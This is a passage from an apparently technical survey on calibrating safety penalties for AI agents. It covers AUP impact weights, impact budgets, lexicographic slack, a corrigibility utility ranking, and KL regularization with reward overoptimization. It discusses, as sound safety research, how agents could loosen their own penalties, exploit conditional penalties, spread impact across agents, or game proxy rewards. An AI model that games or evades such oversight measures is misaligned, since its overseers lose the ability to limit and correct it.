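A designer can make the two bands match by dividing every impact by the impact of that task's useful plan. Each useful plan then has an impact of 1 and each catastrophe an impact of 10, so both bands run from 0.033 to 0.7. A relative weight of 0.15 would suit either task. In the original units, that weight is a λ of 0.075 for the errand and 0.0025 for the programme.

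The designer has to estimate the useful plan's impact before the agent has found the plan. At a relative weight of 0.15, the estimate can be about 4.5 times too high or too low. Beyond that, overestimating leads to catastrophe and underestimating leaves the agent idle, so it is safer to guess low.

Even when the estimate is accurate, the programme's impact allowance is thirty times the errand's. With a relative weight of 0.15, an agent can't gain from a plan with an impact above 13.3 on the errand or above 400 on the programme. The programme's limit is twenty times the impact of the errand's catastrophe, so the weight no longer rules out a catastrophe of that size, and the designer has to rely on the agent having a better plan.

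Scoring the programme from 0 to 30 instead of 0 to 1 has the same effect as dividing its λ by 30. Both tasks can then share one λ, and the designer only has to set how much each is worth. But a valuable task doesn't always need a large impact. Suppose delivering some antivenom is worth thirty ordinary errands, but its useful and catastrophic outcomes have the same impacts as those of a single errand. At λ = 0.1, the useful delivery has a net score of 20.8 and the catastrophe has 28. The catastrophe scores higher because the delivery's value has weakened the penalty relative to the reward, even though the task doesn't require a larger impact.

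Krakovna suggested setting the penalty weight λ according to how much the task matters compared with its side effects. If Armstrong's robot beside the swimming pool had to put out a fire at the other end, she would set λ low so that the robot could take irreversible actions to get there. But a low λ reduces the penalty for every impact, including any that firefighting doesn't require. Giving more weight to particular states or auxiliary goals would still protect things that matter in an emergency, if someone has identified them beforehand.

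Someone must decide how much impact each task needs. The person who assigns the task may have little idea, and will usually prefer an allowance that gets it done. The agent may know best, since it estimates impacts to calculate its penalty, but if it proposed its own allowance, it could loosen the penalty by overstating the useful plan's impact. Armstrong and Levinstein already worry that an AI which calculates its own penalty might loosen it by altering the part of itself that estimates probabilities.

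A designer could instead sort tasks into classes and use one weight for each class. If every task has a band 21 times as wide as its lower end, two classes can cover everything from the errand to the programme. If that multiple is only 3, the designer would need four classes. Doubtful tasks belong in the more cautious class, at least at first, because putting the programme in the errand's class only leaves the agent idle, while putting an errand in the programme's class leads to catastrophe.

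### Tasks that need too much power

Some tasks need so much power that any impact allowance large enough to permit them would be unsafe. Turner concedes that AUP probably wouldn't let an agent single-handedly make the future stable and aligned with human values. That might require stopping dangerous superintelligent AIs before they could act, which takes power, and AUP makes it harder for any agent to gain power, including a well-intentioned one.

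The useful plan now has about as much impact as a catastrophe. Suppose it scores 0.7 and the catastrophe scores 1, and both have an impact of 600. Under the switching rule, the agent does nothing when λ is above 1/600 and chooses the catastrophe when λ is below that. A safe band would exist only if the useful plan's impact were below 420. Dividing both impacts by the same number doesn't help, because their ratio stays the same.

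Turner still expects people to get useful work from AUP agents. Even a badly specified reward carries some information about what people want, so a paperclip agent will prefer plans that make some paperclips. If people dislike what the agent starts to do, they can switch it off, because it hasn't gained power over them. This argument supports giving agents limited tasks, and Turner says people can't just ask such an agent to solve all their problems.

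### Allowing one large effect

Armstrong and Levinstein try to get large benefits without lowering λ. They propose exempting the effect people intend from the penalty and still penalizing all other effects.

One method is to exempt the AI's output. Suppose the AI sends a message, O, and a random device sends one if the AI is off, so that any message the AI sends could also have appeared without it. Let X mean that the AI is on and ¬X that it is off, and let $V_w$ be the values of the many measurements that describe a possible world w. The impact is then

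$$\max_w \bigl|P(V_w \mid X, O) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, O)\bigr|.$$

Both probabilities assume that people received the same message. Whatever people do because of the message happens in both cases, so it doesn't count as impact. The AI could send the design for a cure and incur no penalty for the lives the cure saved.

The agent would also incur no penalty for a message that persuaded someone to start a war. Raising λ can't help, because the measured impact of the message is zero. *high impact from low impact*, a blog post about designs that exempt an output channel from the penalty, says that the exemption "feels like cheating".

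Another method is to have the penalty compare only worlds in which the task succeeds, as in the stock-picking example. In a broader version, the designers promise to announce that the AI's advice was good if it multiplies their fortune by ten within a year. The penalty then compares worlds in which they make that announcement. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it makes likely something that could have happened anyway.

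An AI whose goal is the announcement might trick or force the designers into making it. In this design, the announcement only selects the worlds for comparison. If the AI is off, the designers will presumably make the announcement only because they really got rich, so the AI has to keep the world similar to one where they got rich honestly.

The method works only if success without the AI is reasonably likely. A random device has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the best of a thousand stocks, but its chance of writing out a working cure for a disease is practically zero. A world in which it did so would be so strange that we could take little reassurance from the real world resembling it. Scientists could avoid this problem by drawing up a thousand candidate drugs and asking the AI to choose one. The AI could then greatly improve their chances, but it couldn't give them a drug that nobody had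 thought of. The method is therefore better suited to choosing among existing options than to ambitious invention.

### Two agents who each aim half a laser

Armstrong and Levinstein's most elaborate design divides a task between two AIs. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people have a laser that could deflect it but don't know where to aim. A single low-impact AI would not help, because saving the planet would have an enormous impact.

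The designers therefore build two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice's goal is to output the correct horizontal coordinate, but she is designed to consider only worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds, nobody has the vertical coordinate, so the laser misses. Her answer then changes very little, and she can give the correct number with hardly any penalty. Bob likewise gives the vertical coordinate because he considers only worlds in which Alice is off. In reality both are almost certainly on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

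This design is attractive because each AI can keep a cautious penalty weight meant for small tasks. The large effect comes only from combining their answers. Neither AI is allowed to do anything drastic, such as escaping or hiding something dangerous in its coordinate, because that would have a large impact even with the other AI off.

*high impact from low impact continued* points out a critical flaw. Alice could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if he is on. Her penalty covers only worlds where Bob is off, and the robot is harmless there, so she has no reason to make it safe when Bob is on, even though he almost certainly will be. Any penalty that applies only under a condition that will probably be false has the same flaw.

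The design also breaks down if Alice and Bob can observe each other, for example if they are robots that move around and meet. Each must act as if the other were off, even while watching it work, so each has to invent complicated explanations for what it sees. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behaviour to become undefined, and certainly don't expect them to keep aiming the laser with low impact.

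Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), questioned whether the coordinates themselves would be safe. If people already have a formal mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they could give the problem to a safe AI that only does mathematics, and wouldn't need Alice and Bob. If the AI has to work out the physics itself, its idea of the correct coordinate might exploit an unintended way of influencing the world.

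Most tasks also don't divide into two parts that are useless on their own. One reader suggested splitting any yes-or-no question by pairing it with a hard but inconsequential question that is equally likely to have either answer. Alice could say whether the two questions have the same answer, and Bob could answer the inconsequential one. Neither reply alone would reveal anything about the important question, but together they would settle it. This works for information, but it is much harder to see how two agents could divide the physical work of a research programme this way.

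Armstrong tried to extend the design to physical work in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*. There, the AIs design the motivation of a robot that moves around and aims the laser itself. The laser is imperfect and the asteroid might miss Earth anyway, so good aim reduces the odds of a collision only about tenfold. That change is within the design's limits on shifts in probability. The design thus allows a large benefit partly because the chosen task's outcome was already uncertain.

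For this to work, the robot's idea of low impact has to carry over from worlds where the other AI is off to worlds where it is on. Armstrong and Levinstein give an example of a concept that doesn't: "if ¬X, nothing happens, if X, a nuclear war starts". It fits every case in which the other AI is off but is disastrous when that AI is on. People can see that the concept is artificial, but Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to define the difference between natural and artificial concepts. They also have to stop the robot from deciding that low impact means aiming the laser badly. Conditioning on a successful deflection might help, since success would be easy to recognize.

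### When small impacts add up

Alice and Bob combine their small effects deliberately, but small effects can also add up without anyone planning it. At λ = 0.1, the errand agent gains 0.5 from each errand after the penalty. If people give it a thousand errands, its total impact is 2,000, more than three times that of the research programme's catastrophe. Many of those changes may be harmless or cancel out, so the total need not be a catastrophe. But the agent has no reason to stop under this objective, because it still gains 0.5 from the thousandth errand.

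The stepwise baseline adds to the problem because it includes everything the agent has already changed. A baseline in which the agent never acted would still count earlier changes, but it can also lead the agent to undo its work, as in the example of the vase on the conveyor belt.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* describes how an agent could exceed its allowance even on one task. Suppose pressing a button incurs a penalty of 0.1 and the agent expects to gain 0.5. If bad luck leaves it with nothing, it makes a new plan, which again includes only one penalty of 0.1. After twenty failures, the penalties add up to 2, twice the highest possible score, but the agent still presses the button. The paper proposes adding all past penalties to any new plan that involves acting, but not to a plan to do nothing from then on. Turner suggests resetting the total to zero after a fixed period, such as 100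 years.

If the errand agent followed this rule at λ = 0.1, with each errand scored separately, it would complete three errands and refuse the fourth, which would gain it 0.7 but incur 0.8 in old and new penalties. Lowering λ would allow more errands, but a hundred would require a λ below 0.0035, and any λ below 0.0167 makes the agent choose the catastrophe on its first errand. Within the safe band, it can do at most 20 errands before the total resets. Adding up past penalties limits the damage, but a λ that is safe for one errand soon becomes too strict for a long series.

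With several agents, each may have little or no impact even when their total effect is large. Suppose a thousand agents each draw one unit of water from a reservoir that holds a thousand. If any one of them did nothing, one unit would be left instead of none, so each agent's impact is tiny. If 1,200 agents competed for the water, the reservoir would run dry whatever any single agent did, so no agent would incur a penalty for emptying it, even with a higher λ.

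The designers could compare the outcome with a world in which none of the agents ran. Each agent would then be penalized for the whole empty reservoir, including the water the others took. Turner had already found that this kind of rule gives an agent a reason to stop others from having effects. Exempting the others' effects creates the opposite problem, because an agent may get them to cause effects that it would be penalized for causing itself.

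AUP does discourage some deliberate ways of spreading an impact among agents. Turner argues that creating a high-impact successor is about as impactful as being one, so an agent can't escape the penalty by building a helper to do the damage. He also expects AUP agents to avoid acausal cooperation if they think it would increase their impact. In acausal cooperation, agents coordinate by predicting one another's choices instead of communicating. But the agents at the reservoir have no joint plan, and people may have launched them for unrelated reasons.

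Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. An indifferent AI would have no reason to work with the others on a large plan, but it could still take its unit of water. Alice and Bob's design uses much the same indifference to produce a large effect, so indifference alone can't guarantee that the total effect is small. Armstrong and Levinstein call their proposal a patch for one problem, and warn that people stop patching an idea when they can't think of more objections, which may happen before the idea is safe.

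An operator can limit total impact by limiting the number of agents. At a λ of about 0.35, the highest weight at which the errand agent still works, a plan worth carrying out has an impact of at most about 2.9. If impacts simply add up, the operator can run about 210 such agents on one errand each before their worst-case total reaches 600. The limit is lower if other operators' agents are changing the same parts of the world.

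## Do impact budgets and priority orderings remove the need for a weight?

The penalty weight λ sets the exchange rate between task reward and impact, and designers who can't choose one have other ways to make an agent cautious. They can set an impact budget, a fixed cap on total impact, and let the agent pursue its task freely below it. They can also rank the objectives, so that the agent deals with the more important one first and uses the other only to choose among the plans that remain. Designers still have to choose a number with these methods, but it may be easier to estimate than λ.

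### Impact budgets

With a budget of B, the agent carries out the highest-scoring plan whose impact is at most B. The paperclip agent's modest, good and catastrophic plans score 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with impacts of 1, 2 and 20. It therefore does nothing if B is below 1, chooses the modest plan if B is at least 1 but below 2, the good plan if B is at least 2 but below 20, and the catastrophic plan if B is 20 or more.

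Unlike the weight λ, an impact budget doesn't depend on the units of reward. The task score doesn't need an upper bound either, because no score can make up for exceeding the budget.

The designer also needs less evidence to know that a safe budget exists than to know that a safe weight does. Suppose every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan. Any budget between the largest reasonable impact and the smallest catastrophic one is safe and useful, so the safe budgets span at least a factor of ten, whatever the plans score. For a weight, Turner's full criterion guaranteed a factor of only 4.5 from the same ratio. When the reasonable plans all had very low scores, the criterion needed a ratio of 99 to guarantee a factor of three, whereas a budget needs a ratio of only 3.

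Like a weight, a budget has to be adjusted to the task. The errand from the previous section needs a budget between 2 and 20, and the research programme needs one between 60 and 600, so no single budget suits both.

### The weight as the price of a budget

The weight λ can be read as a Lagrange multiplier, as Lindner and colleagues point out, and a Lagrange multiplier turns a cap into a price. Instead of forbidding impacts above B, the designer lets the agent maximize

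$$u - \lambda\,(I - B),$$

where u is a plan's score and I its impact. The term λB is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect the choice, and the rest is the usual impact-penalized objective. The right λ is the price at which the agent stays within the budget without being forced to.

This weight, λ, reflects how much a small change in the budget would change the agent's score. Cutting the paperclip agent's budget from 2 to 1 would lose it 0.3 points. Moving from the good plan to the catastrophic one would gain it only 1/60 of a point per extra unit of budget. Any λ between 1/60 and 0.3 therefore produces the same plan as a budget of 2.

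For any weight, setting the budget to the impact of the plan the agent chooses at that weight produces the same choice. But some budgets select plans that no weight would. For example, if the catastrophe's impact is 2.5 instead of 20, there is no safe band of weights, yet any budget from 2 to just under 2.5 selects the good plan.

Budgets can select plans that no weight can, and this can also hurt the designer. No weight selects a plan with a score of 0.8 and an impact of 10, because it lies beneath the envelope, but any budget from 10 to just under 20 does. This helps if the plan is to build a second workshop, but it is disastrous if the plan would cause a second kind of catastrophe.

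An agent with a budget also has no reason to leave any of it unused. Suppose the budget is 15 and the agent finds a plan that scores 0.701 with an impact of 15. It will choose this over the good plan, adding 13 units of impact to gain a thousandth of a point. A penalized agent would make that trade only if λ were below about 0.00008. Because the agent with a budget will often end up close to its limit, even a small underestimate of its impact can put it over.

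The agent has more reason to limit its impact if one budget covers a series of tasks. With a total budget of 19, the errand agent can do nine errands with an impact of 2 each before it has to stop, whereas a separate penalty on each errand would never stop it. If the agent plans for the whole series, it has in effect worked out its own λ, because any extra impact on one errand leaves less for the others, where each unit earns 0.35 points. If it considers only one errand at a time, it may use nearly the whole budget on the first.

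### Limits on the average

Researchers usually express a budget as a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent whose actions move it between states and earn it rewards. The constrained version adds the limit on expected cost that Lagrangian methods try to meet.

A limit on expected impact is much weaker than a cap on the impact of every plan. With a limit of 2.9, the paperclip agent does best by choosing the catastrophic plan with 5% probability and the good plan otherwise. This meets the limit exactly and raises its expected score from 0.7 to 0.715. If the agent can randomize, a limit on expected impact is safe only up to 2, whereas a cap on every plan is safe up to just under 20.

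*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) mentions methods that instead limit the tail of the distribution, for example by capping the probability that the cost exceeds some amount. The designer then has to choose both the amount and the probability. A rule that impact may exceed 10 in at most 1% of runs still allows a 1% chance that the agent takes over the steelworks.

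### Putting the task first, with slack

In a lexicographic ordering, the agent compares plans on the first objective and uses the second only to break ties. Exact ties are rare, so the second objective would hardly ever matter. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, therefore let the agent fall short of the optimum on the first objective by a limited amount, called slack, to improve the second. In an example from Wray and Zilberstein's *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, a car that can drive itself on some roads may take a slightly slower route to drive itself for more of the journey.

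Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, apply this to side effects. Their agent has to push a box across a room quickly, and pushing it over a rug makes the rug dirty. The method has three steps:

1. Find the highest expected reward the agent can get from the task alone.
2. Keep the policies whose expected reward is within the slack, δ, of that optimum.
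3. Among these, choose the policy with the smallest penalty for side effects.

To carry out the second step, the planner removes every action in each state that would lose more than (1 − γ)δ of task reward, where γ is the discount factor, the number that reward is multiplied by for each step of delay. Losing that much at every step adds up to δ after discounting. With γ at 0.95 and a slack δ of 2, the agent can give up at most 0.1 at any one step. This keeps the total loss within δ but can be stricter than necessary, since it rules out a single detour that loses 1 even though the total slack is 2.

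Once the designer knows which actions cause side effects, they can calculate how much slack the agent needs to avoid them all. The algorithm solves the task normally, solves it again with the harmful actions disabled, and takes the difference between the two results. If pushing the box over the rug takes 20 moves and going round it takes 23, the required slack is 3 moves. If the rug covers the whole floor, the second problem has no solution, and a person has to decide how much slack to allow.

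Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on box-pushing and on a simulated car that could splash pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. The agent started with no knowledge of side effects and learned to predict them from feedback. When it asked about randomly chosen actions, 500 answers were enough to reduce side effects significantly. In most problems with avoidable side effects, the calculated slack was no more than 15% of the expected task cost, so they used 15% for problems with unavoidable ones. They also tried between 40% and 100% of the calculated slack on the problems with avoidable side effects. Side effects tended to decrease as the slack grew, and the task cost changed little.

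They compared this with a weighted penalty, testing weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reporting results for the best, 0.8. The penalty did badly with a learned model of the side effects but much better with a perfect one, sometimes about as well as an agent that knew all the side effects in advance. The weighted penalty therefore seems to have suffered more from errors in the model, at least in these two small domains.

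Slack has the same drawback as a budget, because the agent will use all of it for even a tiny improvement. In an example from the longer version of this work, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), an agent with a slack of 25% of the optimal reward has an expected side-effect penalty of 3. With a slack of 50%, it gives up another 25% of the optimal reward to reduce the penalty from 3 to 0, which a user may not want.

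Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. The paperclip example shows why. Only the catastrophic plan, taking over the steelworks, achieves the highest possible score of 1. With a slack of 0.3, the good plan also qualifies and has less impact, so the agent chooses it. With a slack of 0.2, only the takeover qualifies, so the agent chooses it even though the designer allowed a 20% loss of performance and thought this generous.

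The catastrophe matters here even when the agent doesn't carry it out, because its score sets the optimum from which the designer measures the loss. For a weaker agent that hadn't discovered the takeover, the optimum would be 0.7, and with a slack of 0.2 it would choose the good plan. If it later found the takeover plan, the same slack would lead to catastrophe. The designer could instead require a score of at least 0.7, which doesn't change as the agent becomes more capable. But this works only if some harmless plan can reach the required score, and if the requirement were 0.75, the agent would choose the catastrophe.

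When no acceptable slack prevents the damage, a person can alter the surroundings, for instance by removing the rug. In Saisubramanian and colleagues' method, a human designer chooses such changes by subtracting each one's cost from the reduction in side effects. They assume both are in the same units, so someone still has to decide how much a clean rug is worth.

Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, extend slack to harm that arises when several agents interact. They report that agents do better when they coordinate to reduce this harm than when they don't, while staying within the slack on their own tasks.

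### Putting safety first

For severe harm, the opposite order seems more natural. The agent minimizes harm first and uses the task only to choose between equally harmless plans. Without any tolerance for added impact, this usually leads to inaction, because the order works like an infinitely large λ and the paperclip agent's only plan with zero impact is to do nothing.

As Saisubramanian and colleagues describe it, an agent designed by Zhang, Durfee and Singh treats every feature of its surroundings as locked unless it is sure it may change that feature. If it then can't do its task, it asks a person which features it may unlock. In a later version, the agent stops working if it finds side effects unavoidable. The person gives permissions instead of setting a penalty weight, which is practical only if there are few enough features to ask about.

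Skalse and colleagues use a tolerance, τ, instead. At each decision, their agent estimates how well every action serves the first objective and keeps those within τ of the best. It then compares the remaining actions on the second objective, and repeats this for any further objectives. They prove that the agent learns a truly lexicographic policy if τ is above zero but smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions. A designer generally can't know that difference beforehand. If τ is larger, the total loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 per decision can add up to a loss of 1.

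A tolerance on impact is a budget measured from the lowest possible impact instead of from zero. If the paperclip agent may exceed that minimum by 2, it chooses the good plan, just as it would with a budget of 2. But when every option does some harm, as for a car about to crash, a budget of zero permits no action, while an agent with a priority ordering still chooses the least harmful one. Skalse and colleagues recommend their method for designers who want as much safety as possible but don't know how much the environment allows.

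One family of their algorithms still trains the agent on a weighted sum of the objectives. To improve the second objective without worsening the first, it sets the weights by adjusting Lagrange multipliers during training, so the designer doesn't choose them.

Skalse and colleagues tested three lexicographic agents, whose first priority was to minimize a safety cost, in simulated environments. In a gridworld with unsafe squares, a random push moved the agent in 10% of steps. The safest agent, one of the three, earned no reward. Every route to the goal probably risked a push into an unsafe square, so an agent that put safety strictly first had no reason to set out. The other two lexicographic agents earned the most reward but were less safe, at about the level of two of the standard constrained methods.

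At a busy road junction, by contrast, no agent learned to avoid collisions much better than one acting at random, but the lexicographic agents still got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. It is a poor fallback for a designer who put safety first, because an agent that can't learn to drive safely keeps learning to reach its destination. The ordering determines what the agent improves first but doesn't set a minimum level of safety below which it must stop.

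A single ordering may not suit every situation. Krakovna's robot by the swimming pool should normally put avoiding spills first, but it should put the fire first in an emergency. *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, 2025) develops planning methods in which the order depends on the context, so a designer has to specify which contexts call for which order.

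### A ranking for corrigible agents

Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a safety-first ordering for corrigible agents, which are agents that let people correct them and switch them off. The agent has five utilities, from the most important to the least:

1. **Deference.** The agent gets +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
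2. **Switch access.** It loses utility if it changes the chance that the off-switch will work.
3. **Truthfulness.** It gets +1 if everything it tells people is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact.** It incurs an AUP penalty between 0 and 1, which it calculates from its beliefs because it can't observe the whole environment.
5. **Task reward.** It gets ordinary reward for useful work, which can't exceed B in either direction.

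Nayebi enforces this ranking with weights. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five utilities, with weights α₁ to α₅ in decreasing order that also satisfy

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5.$$

In the third condition, α₄/α₅ is the penalty weight λ from the familiar trade-off. Two actions can differ by up to 2B in task reward, so the penalty for even the smallest impact, which appears to be $|c_{\min}|$, must exceed 2B. If B is 1, λ must be above 20 when the smallest impact is 0.1 and above 2,000 when it is 0.001. If impacts can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight is enough.

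The designer now only has to find a weight above a minimum, rather than one within a band. But a λ this high would normally make the agent do nothing. Nayebi's first utility partly addresses this by penalizing the agent for switching itself off and rewarding it for making a proposal. A person then decides whether the proposed action goes ahead.

This doesn't ensure that the proposal is useful. The multi-step version of Nayebi's model lets designers include doing nothing among the actions. An agent could then propose to do nothing, collect the full reward for deference and truthfulness, and have no impact. If every useful action has some impact, the third condition ensures that no task reward can make up for that impact.

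Nayebi suggests two changes for cases where the smallest impact is tiny. One rounds every impact up to a multiple of some step ε, so that λ only has to exceed 2B/ε. This keeps the weight manageable but makes the agent even less willing to accept small impacts. The other ignores the first τ units of impact and penalizes only the excess, which leaves room for useful work. The margin τ acts as an impact budget that the agent can exceed at a penalty. If B is 1 and λ is 20, the agent could gain by exceeding τ by up to 0.1, but beyond that the penalty is greater than any possible difference in task reward.

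For a single decision, Nayebi proves that an optimal agent waits for approval, tells the truth and leaves the off-switch working. If the agent's learned utilities or planning are imperfect, the bound on its chance of failure grows in proportion to the errors. The theorem for a series of decisions has a hard condition to meet, that each safety margin exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the combined size of the weighted utilities. The margin for low impact is always less than α₄, while the combined size is more than 4α₄, because the other three safety weights are larger than α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means that reward one step away counts for less than a ninth of reward now. Saisubramanian and colleagues used a γ of 0.95 for their box-pushing agent. Nayebi doesn't present the framework as a ready-made solution for current language models.

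### Which number can a designer estimate?

The settings respond differently when the designer misjudges the catastrophe. The table lists, for different catastrophe scores and impacts, the setting values at which the paperclip agent carries out the modest or the good plan. For budgets and slack, the safe range excludes its upper endpoint.

| Catastrophe's score | Catastrophe's impact | Safe weights | Safe budgets | Safe slack |
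|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.017 to 0.4 | 1 to 20 | 0.3 to 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | None | 1 to 2.5 | 0.3 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 0.003 to 0.4 | 1 to 20 | 0.05 to 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 20 | None | 1 to 20 | 999.3 to 1,000 |

The safe budgets depend only on the plans' impacts, so they don't change if the catastrophe's score rises. The safe amounts of slack depend only on the scores, provided that the measure ranks the catastrophe as having more impact than the useful plans. A designer can therefore use slack with an impact measure that ranks plans correctly but gets the sizes of their impacts wrong. The safe weights depend on both scores and impacts, so an error in either can leave no safe weight.

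An acceptable loss of performance is probably the easiest of these numbers for a user to state, because it is in the units of the task, such as extra minutes or extra fuel, and people often make such judgements. It suits a robot that might dirty a rug, where the best possible performance is well known and harmless. For an agent that might find a catastrophic plan, the designer would need to know how well that plan scores, which is much harder.

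A cap on impact is harder to picture but easier to set safely. A designer who knows one harmless plan that does the job can measure its impact and use that as the budget. This is safe if every catastrophe has a larger measured impact, and the designer doesn't need to know how much larger. If the budget is too low, the agent does less work or none. An exchange rate between impact and reward is the hardest to justify directly, because the two are unlike quantities. But it makes the agent weigh impact against reward at every level, instead of ignoring impact until it reaches a limit.

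A designer could get some of that advantage by combining a cap with slack. The agent would find the best score available within the budget, then choose the lowest-impact plan within the slack of that score. With a budget of 15 and a slack of 0.01, the paperclip agent would reject the plan that scores 0.701 with an impact of 15 and return to the good plan. The catastrophe is over the budget, so its score no longer affects the optimum. Too little slack would lead the agent to cause some unnecessary impact within the budget, and too much would lead it to make fewer paperclips.

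## How do other methods of making agents cautious set their strength?

An impact penalty compares the agent's effects with a baseline. Some other methods compare the agent's behaviour with a policy (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation) that people already trust. Others make the agent plan for the worst of several models of the world. Designers must still choose how strongly to apply these methods, but the settings mean different things from λ and fail in different ways.

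### KL regularization

KL regularization penalizes an agent for departing from a reference policy. Developers use it when they train language models on human feedback. They fit a reward model to people's judgements of the language model's answers, then train the language model for high reward while penalizing it for answering differently from before. The agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

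where π is its policy, π₀ is the reference policy, r is the reward and β is the weight. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the agent's own actions, in units called nats. An action that the agent takes 100 times as often as the reference does contributes ln 100, or 4.6 nats, whenever the agent takes it. If the agent ever takes an action that the reference never takes, the divergence is infinite.

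To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β ln(π\*(a)/π₀(a)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on the agent's policy, and its KL divergence is zero when that policy matches π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is optimal. Under π\*, each action's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

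Suppose the paperclip agent's reference policy does nothing in 50% of runs, carries out the modest plan in 40% and the good plan in 10%, and takes over the steelworks once in a million runs. With the usual scores of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, the optimal policy at each β is:

| β | Nothing | Modest | Good | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 38.5% | 46.0% | 15.5% | 0.0002% |
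| 0.1 | 0.4% | 16.5% | 83.1% | 0.017% |
| 0.05 | Under 0.1% | 1.0% | 98.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.03 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 81.9% | 18.0% |
| 0.02 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 3.0% | 97.0% |

At a very high β, the agent copies the reference instead of doing nothing, so it is only as safe as the reference. As β approaches zero, the agent maximizes reward over everything the reference ever does. In between, the probabilities change smoothly and the catastrophe always has some probability, so no range of β is strictly safe. The designer has to decide what probability of catastrophe is tolerable.

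Like λ, β depends on the units of reward. Developers often avoid this dependence by choosing a target divergence, in nats, and automatically adjusting β during training to keep the divergence near that target.

### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a language model's score changes as the model moves away from its reference. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people because human judgements are expensive. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels, optimized a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score.

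The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score, where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

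The formulas imply that the whole gain disappears at four times the KL divergence of the peak in best-of-n sampling, and at e² times (about 7.4) in reinforcement learning. A budget somewhat above the peak therefore loses only part of the gain, at least when the only danger is worse answers.

The peak is harder to predict for a new system. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same result, so a budget found with one method doesn't suit the other. A language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion, which suggests that a budget may carry over between models of different sizes. Larger reward models and more training data both improved the gold score. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues didn't find an explicit law for the amount of data. A developer who collects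 more human judgements therefore can't calculate how much to raise the budget.

Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty, β. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its reference, and the penalty just made training settle earlier. Choosing β was therefore much like choosing when to stop training. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

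The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on people's preferences and found that the same formula fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

### Errors that need almost no KL to exploit

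A small KL divergence doesn't always limit the damage from a wrong reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in an exponential distribution, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

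The proof builds such a policy. Pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of outcomes above it to c/t. These outcomes are worth more than t each, so they add at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P_0(t)},$$

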